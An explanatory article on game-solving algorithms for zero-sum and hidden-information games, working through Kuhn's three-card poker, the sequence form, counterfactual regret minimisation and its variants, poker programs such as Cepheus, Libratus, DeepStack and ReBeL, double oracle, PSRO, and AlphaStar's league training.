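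In a convex Markov game, a state's value depends on where the player has already been and will go, so value iteration, minimax-Q and V-learning all fail. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2025) proves that two policy gradient methods find an approximate equilibrium with a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, *S*, *A* + *B* and 1/(1 − γ). Both methods penalise one player in proportion to the sum of its squared frequencies. That player then has exactly one best response, which changes only slightly when the opponent's policy changes slightly. One method runs the penalised player's updates to near completion before each step by the opponent, and the other alternates single steps of different sizes. The proof assumes that the game can start in any state and that both players keep exploring at random.

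Independent policy gradient is simpler to analyse in potential games, where a single function rises whenever one player improves its own payoff. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) proves that about 1/ε⁴ samples from a simulator are enough for convex Markov games with such a function. Zero-sum games generally have no such function, so Kalogiannis and colleagues need the penalty and the unequal speeds.

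## How are games with hidden information, such as poker, solved?

Value iteration and the learning methods built on it give each state one value, regardless of how play got there. This fails in poker, because the cards an opponent probably holds after a bet depend on how often they bet with each card. The value of a situation therefore depends on the players' earlier strategies, and an algorithm cannot simply work backwards from the last move.

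### Three-card poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solves a tiny game that has this difficulty. Two players each put one chip into the pot and draw one card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player then passes or bets one more chip. A player facing a bet can fold, giving up the pot, or call, matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

| First player | Second player | First player again | First player's payoff |
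|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | | 1 with the higher card, −1 with the lower |
| Pass | Bet | Fold | −1 |
| Pass | Bet | Call | 2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |
| Bet | Fold | | 1 |
| Bet | Call | | 2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |

There are six possible deals, so the game tree has 30 endings. Each player has six information sets, one for each of three cards at each of two points in the betting.

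Some choices are easy. Nobody should call with a 1 or fold a 3, and the first player loses nothing by always passing at first with a 2. Kuhn describes the rest of the first player's strategy with three probabilities:

- α, the probability of betting at first with a 1, which is a bluff
- β, the probability of calling with a 2 after passing and facing a bet
- γ, the probability of betting at first with a 3

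The first player's strategy is optimal whenever α = γ/3 and β = γ/3 + 1/3, for any γ from 0 to 1. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which is to bluff a third of the time with a 1 after a pass and call a third of the time with a 2 after a bet. The value of the game is −1/18, so the first player loses about 0.056 chips per hand on average.

If the first player makes one bluff for every three honest bets, a second player holding a 2 does equally well by calling or folding. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1, the same as folding. The result depends on the stakes, and if the bet is between one and two times the initial payment, the first player never bluffs at equilibrium.

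### The sequence form

Kuhn first wrote the game as a table with one row or column per complete plan, which gives 27 plans for the first player and 64 for the second. Larger games have far too many plans for this. Using one variable for each action at each information set needs far fewer variables, but the payoff then contains products of one player's own variables, which linear programming cannot handle. For example, the probability that the first player passes with a 2 and later calls is the product of the probabilities of those two actions.

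Von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, explains how to remove them by using one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves. For the first player with a 2, the variables satisfy:

- *x*(pass) + *x*(bet) = 1
- *x*(pass, fold) + *x*(pass, call) = *x*(pass)

Each ending of the game contributes its payoff times the probability of the deal times one variable from each player, so the expected payoff is linear in each player's variables, as in a matrix game. Three-card poker needs 13 variables per player, including one for the empty sequence, and its payoff matrix has 30 non-zero entries, compared with 1,728 entries in Kuhn's table. Dividing *x*(pass, call) by *x*(pass) gives the probability of calling after a pass. The method requires perfect recall, which means players never forget their own moves or what they have seen.

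The linear program for the second player's strategy also has a number *u* for each of the first player's information sets. Each *u* is an upper limit on what the first player can earn from there on, weighted by how often the deal and the second player's moves lead there. For the first player's opening decision with a 2, the constraints are:

- *u*(2) is at least the weighted payoff from betting.
- *u*(2) is at least the weighted payoff when both players pass, plus *u*(2 after a pass and a bet).

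The program minimises *u*(1) + *u*(2) + *u*(3), the limits for the three opening decisions. At the optimum they are −1/3, −1/9 and 7/18, which add up to −1/18.

Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed the modern method, called the sequence form, in the 1990s, though von Stengel credits Romanovskii with a version from 1961. It solves a game with a linear program that grows only in proportion to the game tree. In 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a synthetic poker game with about four million information sets. Full poker games have trees far too large for this method.

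### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, replaces the linear program with a small learner at every information set. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson et al., 2007) introduced it. Like Simultaneous AlphaZero, each learner uses regret matching, which chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive regrets, or uniformly at random if no action has positive regret.

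*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof that this keeps regret low. The proof tracks the sum of the squared positive regrets. When a round adds a new regret *r*(*a*) to each action's old positive regret *R*(*a*), this sum grows by at most 2Σ*R*(*a*)*r*(*a*) + Σ*r*(*a*)². The first term is zero because the player chose actions in proportion to *R*(*a*), and the average of *r*(*a*), weighted by the player's action probabilities, is zero by definition. The sum therefore grows by at most |*A*|*L*² per round, where |*A*| is the number of actions and *L* is the largest difference between two actions' payoffs. After *T* rounds, no action's regret can exceed *L*√(|*A*|*T*).

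To compute regret at an information set, CFR gives each action a counterfactual value. This is the sum of the action's expected payoffs over all the situations in the information set, each weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to it. The weights ignore the probabilities of the player's own earlier moves, as if the player had played to reach the information set.

Leaving out the player's own probabilities is what makes the local regrets add up. Compare the player's current strategy with some fixed alternative, and switch to the alternative one decision at a time, from the start of the game to the end. The total gain is exactly the sum, over all information sets, of two factors multiplied together:

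- the probability that the alternative's own moves lead to the information set
- the counterfactual gain from using the alternative's mixture there

The first factor is the same in every round because the alternative does not change, so the gains of all rounds at one information set can be added before multiplying. Since the first factor is also at most 1, the player's total regret is at most the sum, over all information sets, of the largest positive regret at each. This step would fail if the local regrets included the player's own reach probabilities, because the weights would then change from round to round.

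Together, the two results bound the rate of convergence. With |*I*| information sets per player, a player's average regret after *T* iterations is at most *L*|*I*|√|*A*|/√*T*. The average strategies therefore converge to equilibrium, by the same argument as for matrix games. In three-card poker, payoffs run from −2 to 2, so *L* = 4 and each player's average regret is at most about 34/√*T*. This guarantees a duality gap of at most 0.01 after about 46 million iterations. In practice CFR is much faster, partly because the bound treats every information set as if the player always reached it.

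### Two iterations by hand

Suppose both players start by choosing every action half the time, and consider the first player's opening decision with a 1.

1. In the first iteration, betting earns 1 if the opponent folds and −2 if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. Passing earns −1 if the opponent also passes. If the opponent bets, the first player folds or calls at random and loses 1.5 on average, so passing earns −1.25 overall.
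2. The even mixture earns −0.875. The first player draws a 1 a third of the time, so the counterfactual regrets are (−0.5 + 0.875)/3 = 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing. Regret matching now bets every time.
3. The same calculation at the other information sets makes the first player bet with every card. The second player now bets after any pass, calls with a 2 or a 3, and folds a 1.
4. In the second iteration, bluffing with a 1 therefore loses 2 every time. Passing and then folding loses only 1, so passing gains a regret of 1/3 and betting gains none.
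5. The totals are −1/8 + 1/3 = 5/24 for passing and 3/24 for betting. In the third iteration the first player bluffs with probability 3/8.

The second iteration also shows why regrets must not be weighted by the player's own probabilities. The first player now always bets with a 2, so they never face a bet after passing. Weighting by actual play would therefore leave the regrets for that decision unchanged. The counterfactual update still changes them, because folding there would be worse than calling.

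In any game with several steps, the average strategy must weight each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the decision, so the second iteration has zero weight in the average probability of calling with a 2. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, say the most common misunderstanding of CFR is expecting the final strategy to converge, when the guarantee covers only the average strategy.

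### Faster versions of CFR

The main variants change how the learner adds up its regrets. The table shows the effect on the example when both players update at the same time.

| Method | Treatment of past regret | Bluffing probability in the third iteration |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | Adds up all regrets | 3/8 |
| CFR+ | Resets negative totals to zero after every iteration | 3/11 |
| Discounted CFR | After iteration *t*, multiplies positive totals by *t*^1.5/(*t*^1.5 + 1) and negative totals by 1/2 | 3/16 |
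| Predictive CFR+ | Keeps the totals of CFR+, but counts the latest regret twice when choosing the next strategy | 3/19 |

All three variants adjust faster than CFR when bluffing every time turns out to be a mistake. CFR has the same weakness as optimistic multiplicative weights, because an action must make up for its old total before the player will try it again. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the player can switch at once. Tammelin and colleagues prove that CFR+ has the same 1/√*T* guarantee as CFR, but it converged much faster in their experiments. On random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix games, CFR took 510 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.001 and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

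CFR+ also weights iteration *t* by *t* in the average, and it updates the players in turn, so that each responds to the opponent's newest strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, report that taking turns often makes the method 10 to 100 times faster, which existing theory does not explain. Alternation permanently adds the information about the opponent's new strategy to the regret totals, while a predictive method given the same information uses it once and discards it. In their tests on a family of 2 × 2 games, the predictive method's duality gap was 5 to 154 times larger, with a median of about 29. This result contradicts the popular explanation that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect forecast.

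*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* describes predictive CFR+ as the best method on most benchmark games, though not on those based on poker. But on one 3 × 3 matrix game, its regret-matching rule converges only at the rate 1/√*T*. The paper attributes this to the size of the regret totals. Large totals keep the player's strategy from changing quickly, but when they shrink, the strategy changes abruptly and becomes hard for the opponent to predict. The paper's method, IREG-PRM+, shifts its predictions so that the totals never shrink. It converges at the rate 1/*T* in matrix games and performs as well as the predictive method or better.

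The strongest published results for tabular methods, which store numbers for every information set, come from an automated search. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The search produced VAD-CFR, which combines discounting with prediction and leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. Compared with seven methods designed by people, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability after 1,000 iterations on 15 of 18 small games and was in the top three on the other three.

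Some of that lead comes from tuning. WOP-CFR, a simpler version that keeps only the most important ideas, was about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on the 14 games outside the search, but about six times more exploitable on the four games the search used. The 500 discarded iterations are also exactly half the test's length, so the lead might be smaller at other lengths.

Using hardware better can help more than improving the update rule. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrite CFR and its variants as matrix operations, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Their program is up to 10,000 times faster than the CPU versions in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's general library of games and algorithms.

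### Solving limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and it has about 3 × 10^14 information sets. In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues could not store a strategy that large, so they used abstraction, which merges similar situations. They sorted card sequences into ten groups of similar strength in each betting round, which left 57 million information sets. They then ran counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) for two billion iterations in less than 14 days on four processors. Each iteration dealt one random combination of groups. The resulting strategy lost 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand to the worst-case opponent within the simplified game, though it could lose more in the real one. The general CFR bound on this loss after two billion iterations is more than a thousand times the largest possible loss.

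Cepheus, the program that Tammelin and colleagues describe, dropped the card abstraction in 2015. It ran CFR+ on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Rounding and compression reduced the storage for the regrets and strategy from 262 TiB to 10.9 TiB. The final strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Confirming an advantage of 10 thousandths with 95% confidence takes over a million hands, and an advantage ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many. Tammelin and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially solved", because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from an exact equilibrium. Cepheus plays the last strategy that CFR+ produced, which converged faster than the average strategy, although the theoretical guarantee covers only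 the average.

To spread the work across many machines, Cepheus split the game into 110,565 subgames after the second betting round. The machines solved these subgames jointly. In every iteration, a central machine sent out the probabilities of reaching each subgame, and the others sent back counterfactual values.

### Why a subgame cannot be solved alone

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has about 10^160 decision points, too many for any computer to store. A program has to work out its strategy for the current situation during play, as chess programs do. It also has to consider how the players reached that situation, which a chess program can ignore.

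Three-card poker shows why part of a hidden-information game can't always be solved alone. Suppose the first player follows an equilibrium strategy and bets, and the second player holds a 2. Calling and folding both lose 1 on average, so if we solve this part of the game alone, any probability of calling is optimal. In the whole game, only a probability of 1/3 is optimal. If the second player always folds a 2, the first player can bluff whenever they hold a 1, which raises their payoff from −1/18 to 1/9. If the second player always calls with a 2, the first player can stop bluffing and bet whenever they hold a 3, for a payoff of 1/18. The isolated solution ignores these responses because it treats the first player's betting frequencies as fixed.

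In 2014 Burch, Johanson and Bowling published a way to re-solve a subgame safely. Their method adds a choice for the opponent, who can, for each possible card, enter the subgame or take the payoff for that card under the solution of the whole game.

In the example, the payments are the values of passing, which are −1 with a 1 and 7/6 with a 3. Let *c* be the second player's probability of calling with a 2.

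- With a 1, entering earns the first player (−1 − 3*c*)/2, which is better than the payment if *c* is below 1/3.
- With a 3, entering earns 1 + *c*/2, which is better than the payment if *c* is above 1/3.

A first player with a 2 always takes the payment. The second player must choose *c* = 1/3, the equilibrium probability, to minimise the first player's total. In general, if the payments are exact, the re-solved strategy is no more exploitable than the original. In large games the payments are estimates, and errors in them can make the strategy more exploitable.

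### DeepStack and Libratus

In a match that ended in January 2017, Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Its design has three parts:

1. Before the match, it computed a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, using an abstraction with fewer card groups and bet sizes.
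2. From the third betting round on, it solved the rest of the hand in much finer detail with safe subgame solving. When an opponent made a bet that was missing from its plan, it solved a new subgame that included that exact bet.
3. Each night it looked at the bet sizes its opponents had used most and added some of them to the blueprint.

Computing the blueprint with even a moderate number of passes through the game tree would have taken too much computation. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes the usual solution, Monte Carlo CFR, which updates only a random sample of the tree in each iteration. Brown and Sandholm later applied blueprints and search to six-player poker, where the equilibrium guarantees no longer hold.

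DeepStack, from a team at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, beat professionals in a study in late 2016. It re-solves the current situation with CFR every time it has to act, rather than following a blueprint for the whole game. It looks only a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows.

The value of a poker position depends on each player's range, which is the set of probabilities for the cards that player may hold, so a single number per position is not enough. In three-card poker, for example, a second player with a 2 should fold to a bet if the first player bets only with a 3, but should call if the first player also bets with every 1. DeepStack's network takes both players' ranges, the pot and the public cards as input, and gives a value for every hand that each player could hold. Its training data consisted of about 11 million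 randomly generated situations that CFR had solved. DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand, but only 11 of the professionals completed the 3,000 hands they were asked to play.

### ReBeL and Student of Games

DeepStack trained on situations from a generator that its designers wrote for poker. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, gets its training situations from self-play, as AlphaZero does. It treats the public information and both players' ranges as a single state, called a public belief state. At each state, it uses CFR to solve a limited subgame, and a neural network estimates the values where the subgame stops. The value of the solved subgame then becomes a training example for the same network.

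CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy across iterations, so during training ReBeL stops at a random iteration and plays that iteration's strategy. An opponent who does not know which iteration was chosen is effectively playing against the average. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of Libratus's four opponents, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. ReBeL used much less poker knowledge than the earlier programs.

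Student of Games, which DeepMind and collaborators published in 2023, extends this approach to games without hidden information. Like AlphaZero, it gradually grows its search tree towards promising moves, but it updates the strategies with CFR. The same algorithm plays chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which several detectives chase a hidden player. It beat Slumbot, a strong public poker program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. At Go it was much weaker than AlphaZero, which is specialised for games without hidden information, and won only 0.5% of games against AlphaZero's strongest version.

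### Neural networks in place of tables

Search programs need a neural network only to estimate values, but other methods replace the regret tables with networks and so need no abstraction. In 2019, *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* introduced the first such method to succeed in large games. The paper points out that abstraction is circular, because deciding which situations to merge requires some knowledge of the equilibrium.

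Deep CFR plays through part of the game many times in each iteration. It tries every action of the player it is updating, but samples one action for the opponent and one outcome for each deal. It stores the resulting regrets, and a network learns to predict them from the cards and the betting. A second network learns the average strategy.

Trying all of one player's actions keeps the regret estimates fairly accurate, but it takes a lot of computation. If a player makes ten decisions with three actions each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations to try. This method also requires a simulator that can go back to an earlier point in the game.

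Sampling one action at every decision avoids both problems but makes the estimates very noisy. As in learning from bandit feedback, the algorithm has to divide each payoff by the probability of sampling the player's moves. If it samples evenly among three actions, a payoff that follows ten of the player's decisions is multiplied by 3^10, or 59,049. Most of the sampled regrets for a given action are then zero and a few are very large, which makes them hard for a network to learn.

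DREAM, which Steinberger, Lerer and Brown published in 2020, reduces this noise with a baseline. A network predicts the value of each action, and the algorithm multiplies only the difference between the actual result and the prediction by the large factor, then adds the prediction back. The estimate is correct on average even if the prediction is poor, and the noise shrinks as the prediction improves. But imperfect predictions and random outcomes still leave some noise, which the large factor multiplies.

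ESCHER (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removes the importance-sampling factor. It trains a network to estimate the value of each action given both players' hidden cards, and computes regrets directly from these estimates. The player being updated samples its moves from a strategy that stays fixed throughout training. Some information sets still come up more often than others, but that player's contribution to each one's frequency is the same in every iteration. This multiplies all the regrets at an information set by the same constant, which does not affect regret matching because it depends only on their ratios. However, errors in the value network bias the regrets, and more sampling does not remove this bias.

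Neural CFR methods mostly imitate the original CFR, although the improved variants are much faster in tabular form. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, built a neural method on the discounted and predictive variants. It learns from sampled play without a model of the game. In their tests, it converged faster than other neural CFR methods and played better in a large poker game.

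## Can an equilibrium be built from a growing set of strategies?

Counterfactual regret minimisation and its neural versions compute action probabilities for every information set. Another family of methods keeps a small set of complete strategies, finds an equilibrium among them, and adds another strategy whenever one would beat that equilibrium. This works well when an equilibrium needs only a few strategies. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), studied a robot that crosses a room while an opponent decides where to hide a sensor. The opponent had 32 possible placements, but the equilibrium put 99% of the probability on four of them.

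### Double oracle

Their algorithm is called double oracle, because it needs a routine (an "oracle") for each player that returns a best response to any given opponent mixture. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a list with one strategy, chosen arbitrarily.
2. Solve the small game in which players may use only the strategies on their lists, for example by linear programming.
3. For each player, find the best response in the full game to the opponent's mixture from step 2.
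4. If neither best response improves on the small game's value, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the algorithm takes three rounds:

| Round | Each player's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
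| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | nothing improves | 0 |

Fictitious play still had a duality gap of 0.044 in this game after 900 rounds. But double oracle had to find every strategy first, and its second round made no progress.

The two best responses also give the duality gap of the current mixtures, so the algorithm can stop once the gap is small enough.

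The algorithm stops when neither player's best response is new. This must happen because each player has finitely many pure strategies and every earlier round adds at least one new strategy to a list. When the algorithm stops, the first player's best response to the second player's mixture is already on the first player's list. No strategy on that list earns more than the small game's value against that mixture, so no strategy in the full game does either. The same argument applies to the second player, so their mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game.

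On a grid of 54 × 45 cells with 32 sensor placements, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and 15 rounds, while a linear program for the whole game took 56.8 seconds. With 135 × 113 cells and 92 placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds and the linear program took 8,713, though the linear program was also running short of memory. Finding the robot's best response is a shortest-path problem, which standard methods solve quickly, but it still took at least 90% of double oracle's running time.

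### Games that need exponentially many rounds

The finiteness argument bounds the number of rounds only by the number of strategies, which can be 10^30 even in a small Markov game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the algorithm usually needs tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, but they also construct games in which it needs exponentially many.

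In one of these games, both players secretly choose a whole number below *n*. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number, *n* − 1. But the best response to 5 is 6, because it wins 2 and any larger number wins only 1. Double oracle therefore moves up one number per round, and until it reaches *n* − 1, an opponent can win 2 by choosing the next number.

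The players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time without seeing each other's digits, so a game with 20 steps and a few states per step gives them about a million numbers to choose from. If the two starting numbers are random, the larger is on average about two thirds of the way up the range. The algorithm then needs roughly 350,000 rounds to find an equilibrium that uses a single strategy.

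Best responses in this game are unique, so a better rule for breaking ties would not help. It would not help in a second game either, where one player must guess a string of binary digits that the other chooses. The equilibrium there mixes over all the strings, so finding it exactly takes exponentially many rounds, although getting within ε of it takes only on the order of 1/ε rounds. Zhang and Sandholm's other examples have equilibria that use only one or two strategies, but they depend on ties. One of them, in which players can see the state of the game, needs the oracle to return the least helpful of several equally good responses. For game trees in which players see everything, Zhang and Sandholm also assume the worst starting strategies and the worst choice among the small game's equilibria. They left open whether double oracle can be this slow on game trees without these worst-case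 assumptions.

Some variants avoid the problem on game trees by mixing at every decision instead of choosing a complete plan before the game. Zhang and Sandholm cite two, sequence-form double oracle (2014) and extensive-form double oracle (2021), whose number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the game.

### Policy-space response oracles

An exact best response is out of reach in a game like StarCraft. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They called the method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Each player starts with a random policy, and every round has three parts:

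- Each player trains a new neural network against the opponent's current mixture. At the start of each training game, the program draws one of the opponent's stored policies from that mixture.
- The new networks join the lists, and simulated games estimate the missing entries in the payoff table between all stored policies.
- A solver computes new mixtures from the table.

While one player trains, the opponent's policies and their probabilities stay fixed, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning applies. This removes the constantly changing opponent that makes independent learners cycle. To play the final mixture, a player draws one of the stored networks at the start of each game. Keeping only these networks takes far less storage than saving a copy after every update.

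PSRO reduces to different algorithms depending on the solver used in the third step. If the solver puts all the probability on the opponent's newest policy, each player trains a best response to the other's latest policy. Equal weights on all stored policies give fictitious play, and an equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred solvers that give every stored policy some minimum probability, because a network trained only against an equilibrium mixture never encounters the situations that the mixture avoids.

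The main drawback is that every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each player. If one policy takes a day to train, fifty rounds for two players take a hundred days of training. Much of this training is repeated, since a network that starts from scratch must relearn the basic skills of the game. The rounds also cannot simply run in parallel, because each one needs the policies from the previous round. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version that fixes the number of rounds in advance and trains the policies for all of them at once, each against the latest copies of the policies from earlier rounds. This is faster but less accurate, because the opponents are still changing.

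Learned responses also make the stopping rule less reliable, because training may fail to find an improvement that exists. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that with an approximate oracle, double oracle stops at an approximate equilibrium. It also describes the common shortcut of stopping when the small game's value hardly changes from one round to the next. This shortcut can stop far from an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the small game's value is 0 in all three rounds, so the shortcut would stop in the second round with both players always choosing paper.

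### Choosing the mixture to train against

The second round also shows that the small game's equilibrium can be easier to exploit than another mix of the same strategies. When both players are limited to rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always choose paper, which loses 1 per play to scissors. A player who chooses rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 loses at most 1/3 per play on average to any opponent.

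Anytime PSRO (2022) looks for this second kind of mixture, the combination of the player's listed strategies that loses least to its strongest opponent in the full game. Adding a strategy to the list leaves every earlier mixture available, so exploitability never rises if the calculations are exact. In rock-paper-scissors it would go from 1 to 1/3 to 0. Finding the mixture takes more training because a best-response network must keep learning against it while regret matching adjusts it. Efficient PSRO (2022) looks for the same mixture.

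In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any number *N* and any solver that uses only the small game's payoffs, there is a game with *N* strategies per player in which PSRO either adds every strategy before reaching equilibrium or never reaches it. In some of these games, the equilibrium uses only *S* strategies, and a solver with access to the full payoff table would finish in at most *S* + 2 rounds, but no real solver has that access in a large game.

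Global PSRO trains several candidate responses, each to a different mixture of the strategies on its list. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that candidate joined the list, and it keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. A single network that takes the mixture as an input represents all the candidates, so they don't have to be trained separately. With the same number of game steps, Global PSRO's lists supported less exploitable mixtures than those of other PSRO variants in every game tested except Kuhn's three-card poker, where the game restricted to the listed strategies soon resembles the full game.

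A program can also save computation by not solving the small game fully. Online double oracle runs multiplicative weights on the current lists and checks regularly for a better response. After *T* rounds its exploitability is at most of the order of √(*k* ln *k*/*T*), where *k* is the final length of the longer list. For multiplicative weights on all *n* strategies, the bound is √(ln *n*/*T*). This is lower if *k* is 50 and *n* is 10^30, but the growing list lets the program store 50 weights instead of 10^30.

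When online double oracle adds a strategy, it resets all the weights to be equal, which discards what it has learned. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. This takes one calculation, because a strategy's total payoff against all past opponents equals its payoff against their average times the number of rounds. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The bound improves to the order of √(*k*/*T*), but it covers only opponents who use strategies on the final lists, and it requires that new strategies do not receive too much of the total probability each time they are added.

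### Neural fictitious self-play

PSRO stores every policy it trains. An earlier method, neural fictitious self-play, needs only two networks per player (Heinrich and Silver, 2016, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*). One network uses Q-learning to learn a best response to the opponent. The other learns to imitate the player's own past best responses, and so approximates the average strategy that fictitious play needs.

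If both players always used their average networks, those networks would have no examples of best-response play to imitate. Before each game, each player therefore randomly selects its best-response network with probability 0.1 and its average network otherwise. Each player keeps its selected network for the whole game, so the recorded moves contain each situation as often as the best response reached it, as a correct average requires.

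The two networks also need different memories. The best-response network learns from recent games, since the opponent keeps changing. The average network needs a representative sample of the whole history, so its memory keeps every past move with equal probability. After 20 million recorded moves, a memory with room for 2 million holds each move with probability 1/10. When Heinrich and Silver replaced this sample with the most recent moves, training diverged on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards.

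When the coin always chose the best response, the system amounted to ordinary deep Q-learning in self-play, with the average strategy recorded but never played. In that test, neither the current strategy nor the average approached equilibrium. The average network therefore both stores the final answer and helps training, because it changes slowly and so gives the opponent a steady target. In limit hold'em, the full method lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the three best programs of a 2014 competition, all of which relied on poker expertise.

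Lanctot and colleagues found that in Leduc poker, PSRO at first improved faster than neural fictitious self-play but ended up more exploitable. They suspected that neural fictitious self-play mixes more accurately deep in the game because it averages at every decision, whereas PSRO draws a complete policy at the start.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system trained with a population is AlphaStar, which DeepMind (2019) built for StarCraft II. In this video game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with one of three races each, and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained networks to imitate human games. They then put twelve agents into a "league":

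- Three main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and against all past players in the league, meeting the opponents they lost to more often.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played against the whole league, to find weaknesses that all its members shared.

The exploiters did not have to be strong in general. They resemble PSRO's best responses, and the main agents learned to defend against the strategies the exploiters found. Training periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network so that they would find different strategies. The method did not choose opponents by solving a payoff table, and it has no proof of convergence.

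Each agent trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, and the league accumulated almost 900 players. In a smaller test on a single map, adding both kinds of exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, which corresponds to winning about 84% of games. Agents trained by plain self-play also earned a high rating, but they lost more often to their own earlier versions.

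On the official game server, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The imitation network alone ranked above 84% of them. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games did not measure how well people could exploit it through repeated play.

### When a varied population is needed

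AlphaZero reached the highest level of play in chess and Go without a league. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. In this picture, a game's strategies form an upright spinning top. Height is overall strength, and width is the number of strategies of similar strength that beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle, because there are many mediocre styles.

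Suppose a game has weak versions of rock, paper and scissors, plus a master strategy that beats all three. A learner that accepts any strategy that beats its latest one can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. If each new strategy must beat all three, only the master strategy qualifies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this. They sort strategies into groups by finding an equilibrium of the game, removing the strategies it uses, and repeating the process on the rest. If a population contains an entire group, any strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a stronger group.

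The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues show that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player announces a number through where they place their first stones. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible, and the players can agree in advance which numbers beat which to produce any pattern of wins and losses. Sensible people would not play these strategies, but a learning algorithm that starts from random play might pass through similar ones. A learner needs a smaller population if it starts at a higher skill level, either by imitating people, as AlphaStar did, or by searching ahead, as AlphaZero does.

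To test the idea, they sampled about 1,000 strategies per game from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. Real games, such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, had the predicted shape. They then simulated a learner that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of its population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but in almost all the real games, populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategy.

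The samples were tiny compared with the games, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies. The theorem also requires a new strategy to beat every member of the population, which is stricter than the usual training aim of winning on average. A designer cannot work out the right population size without going through the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

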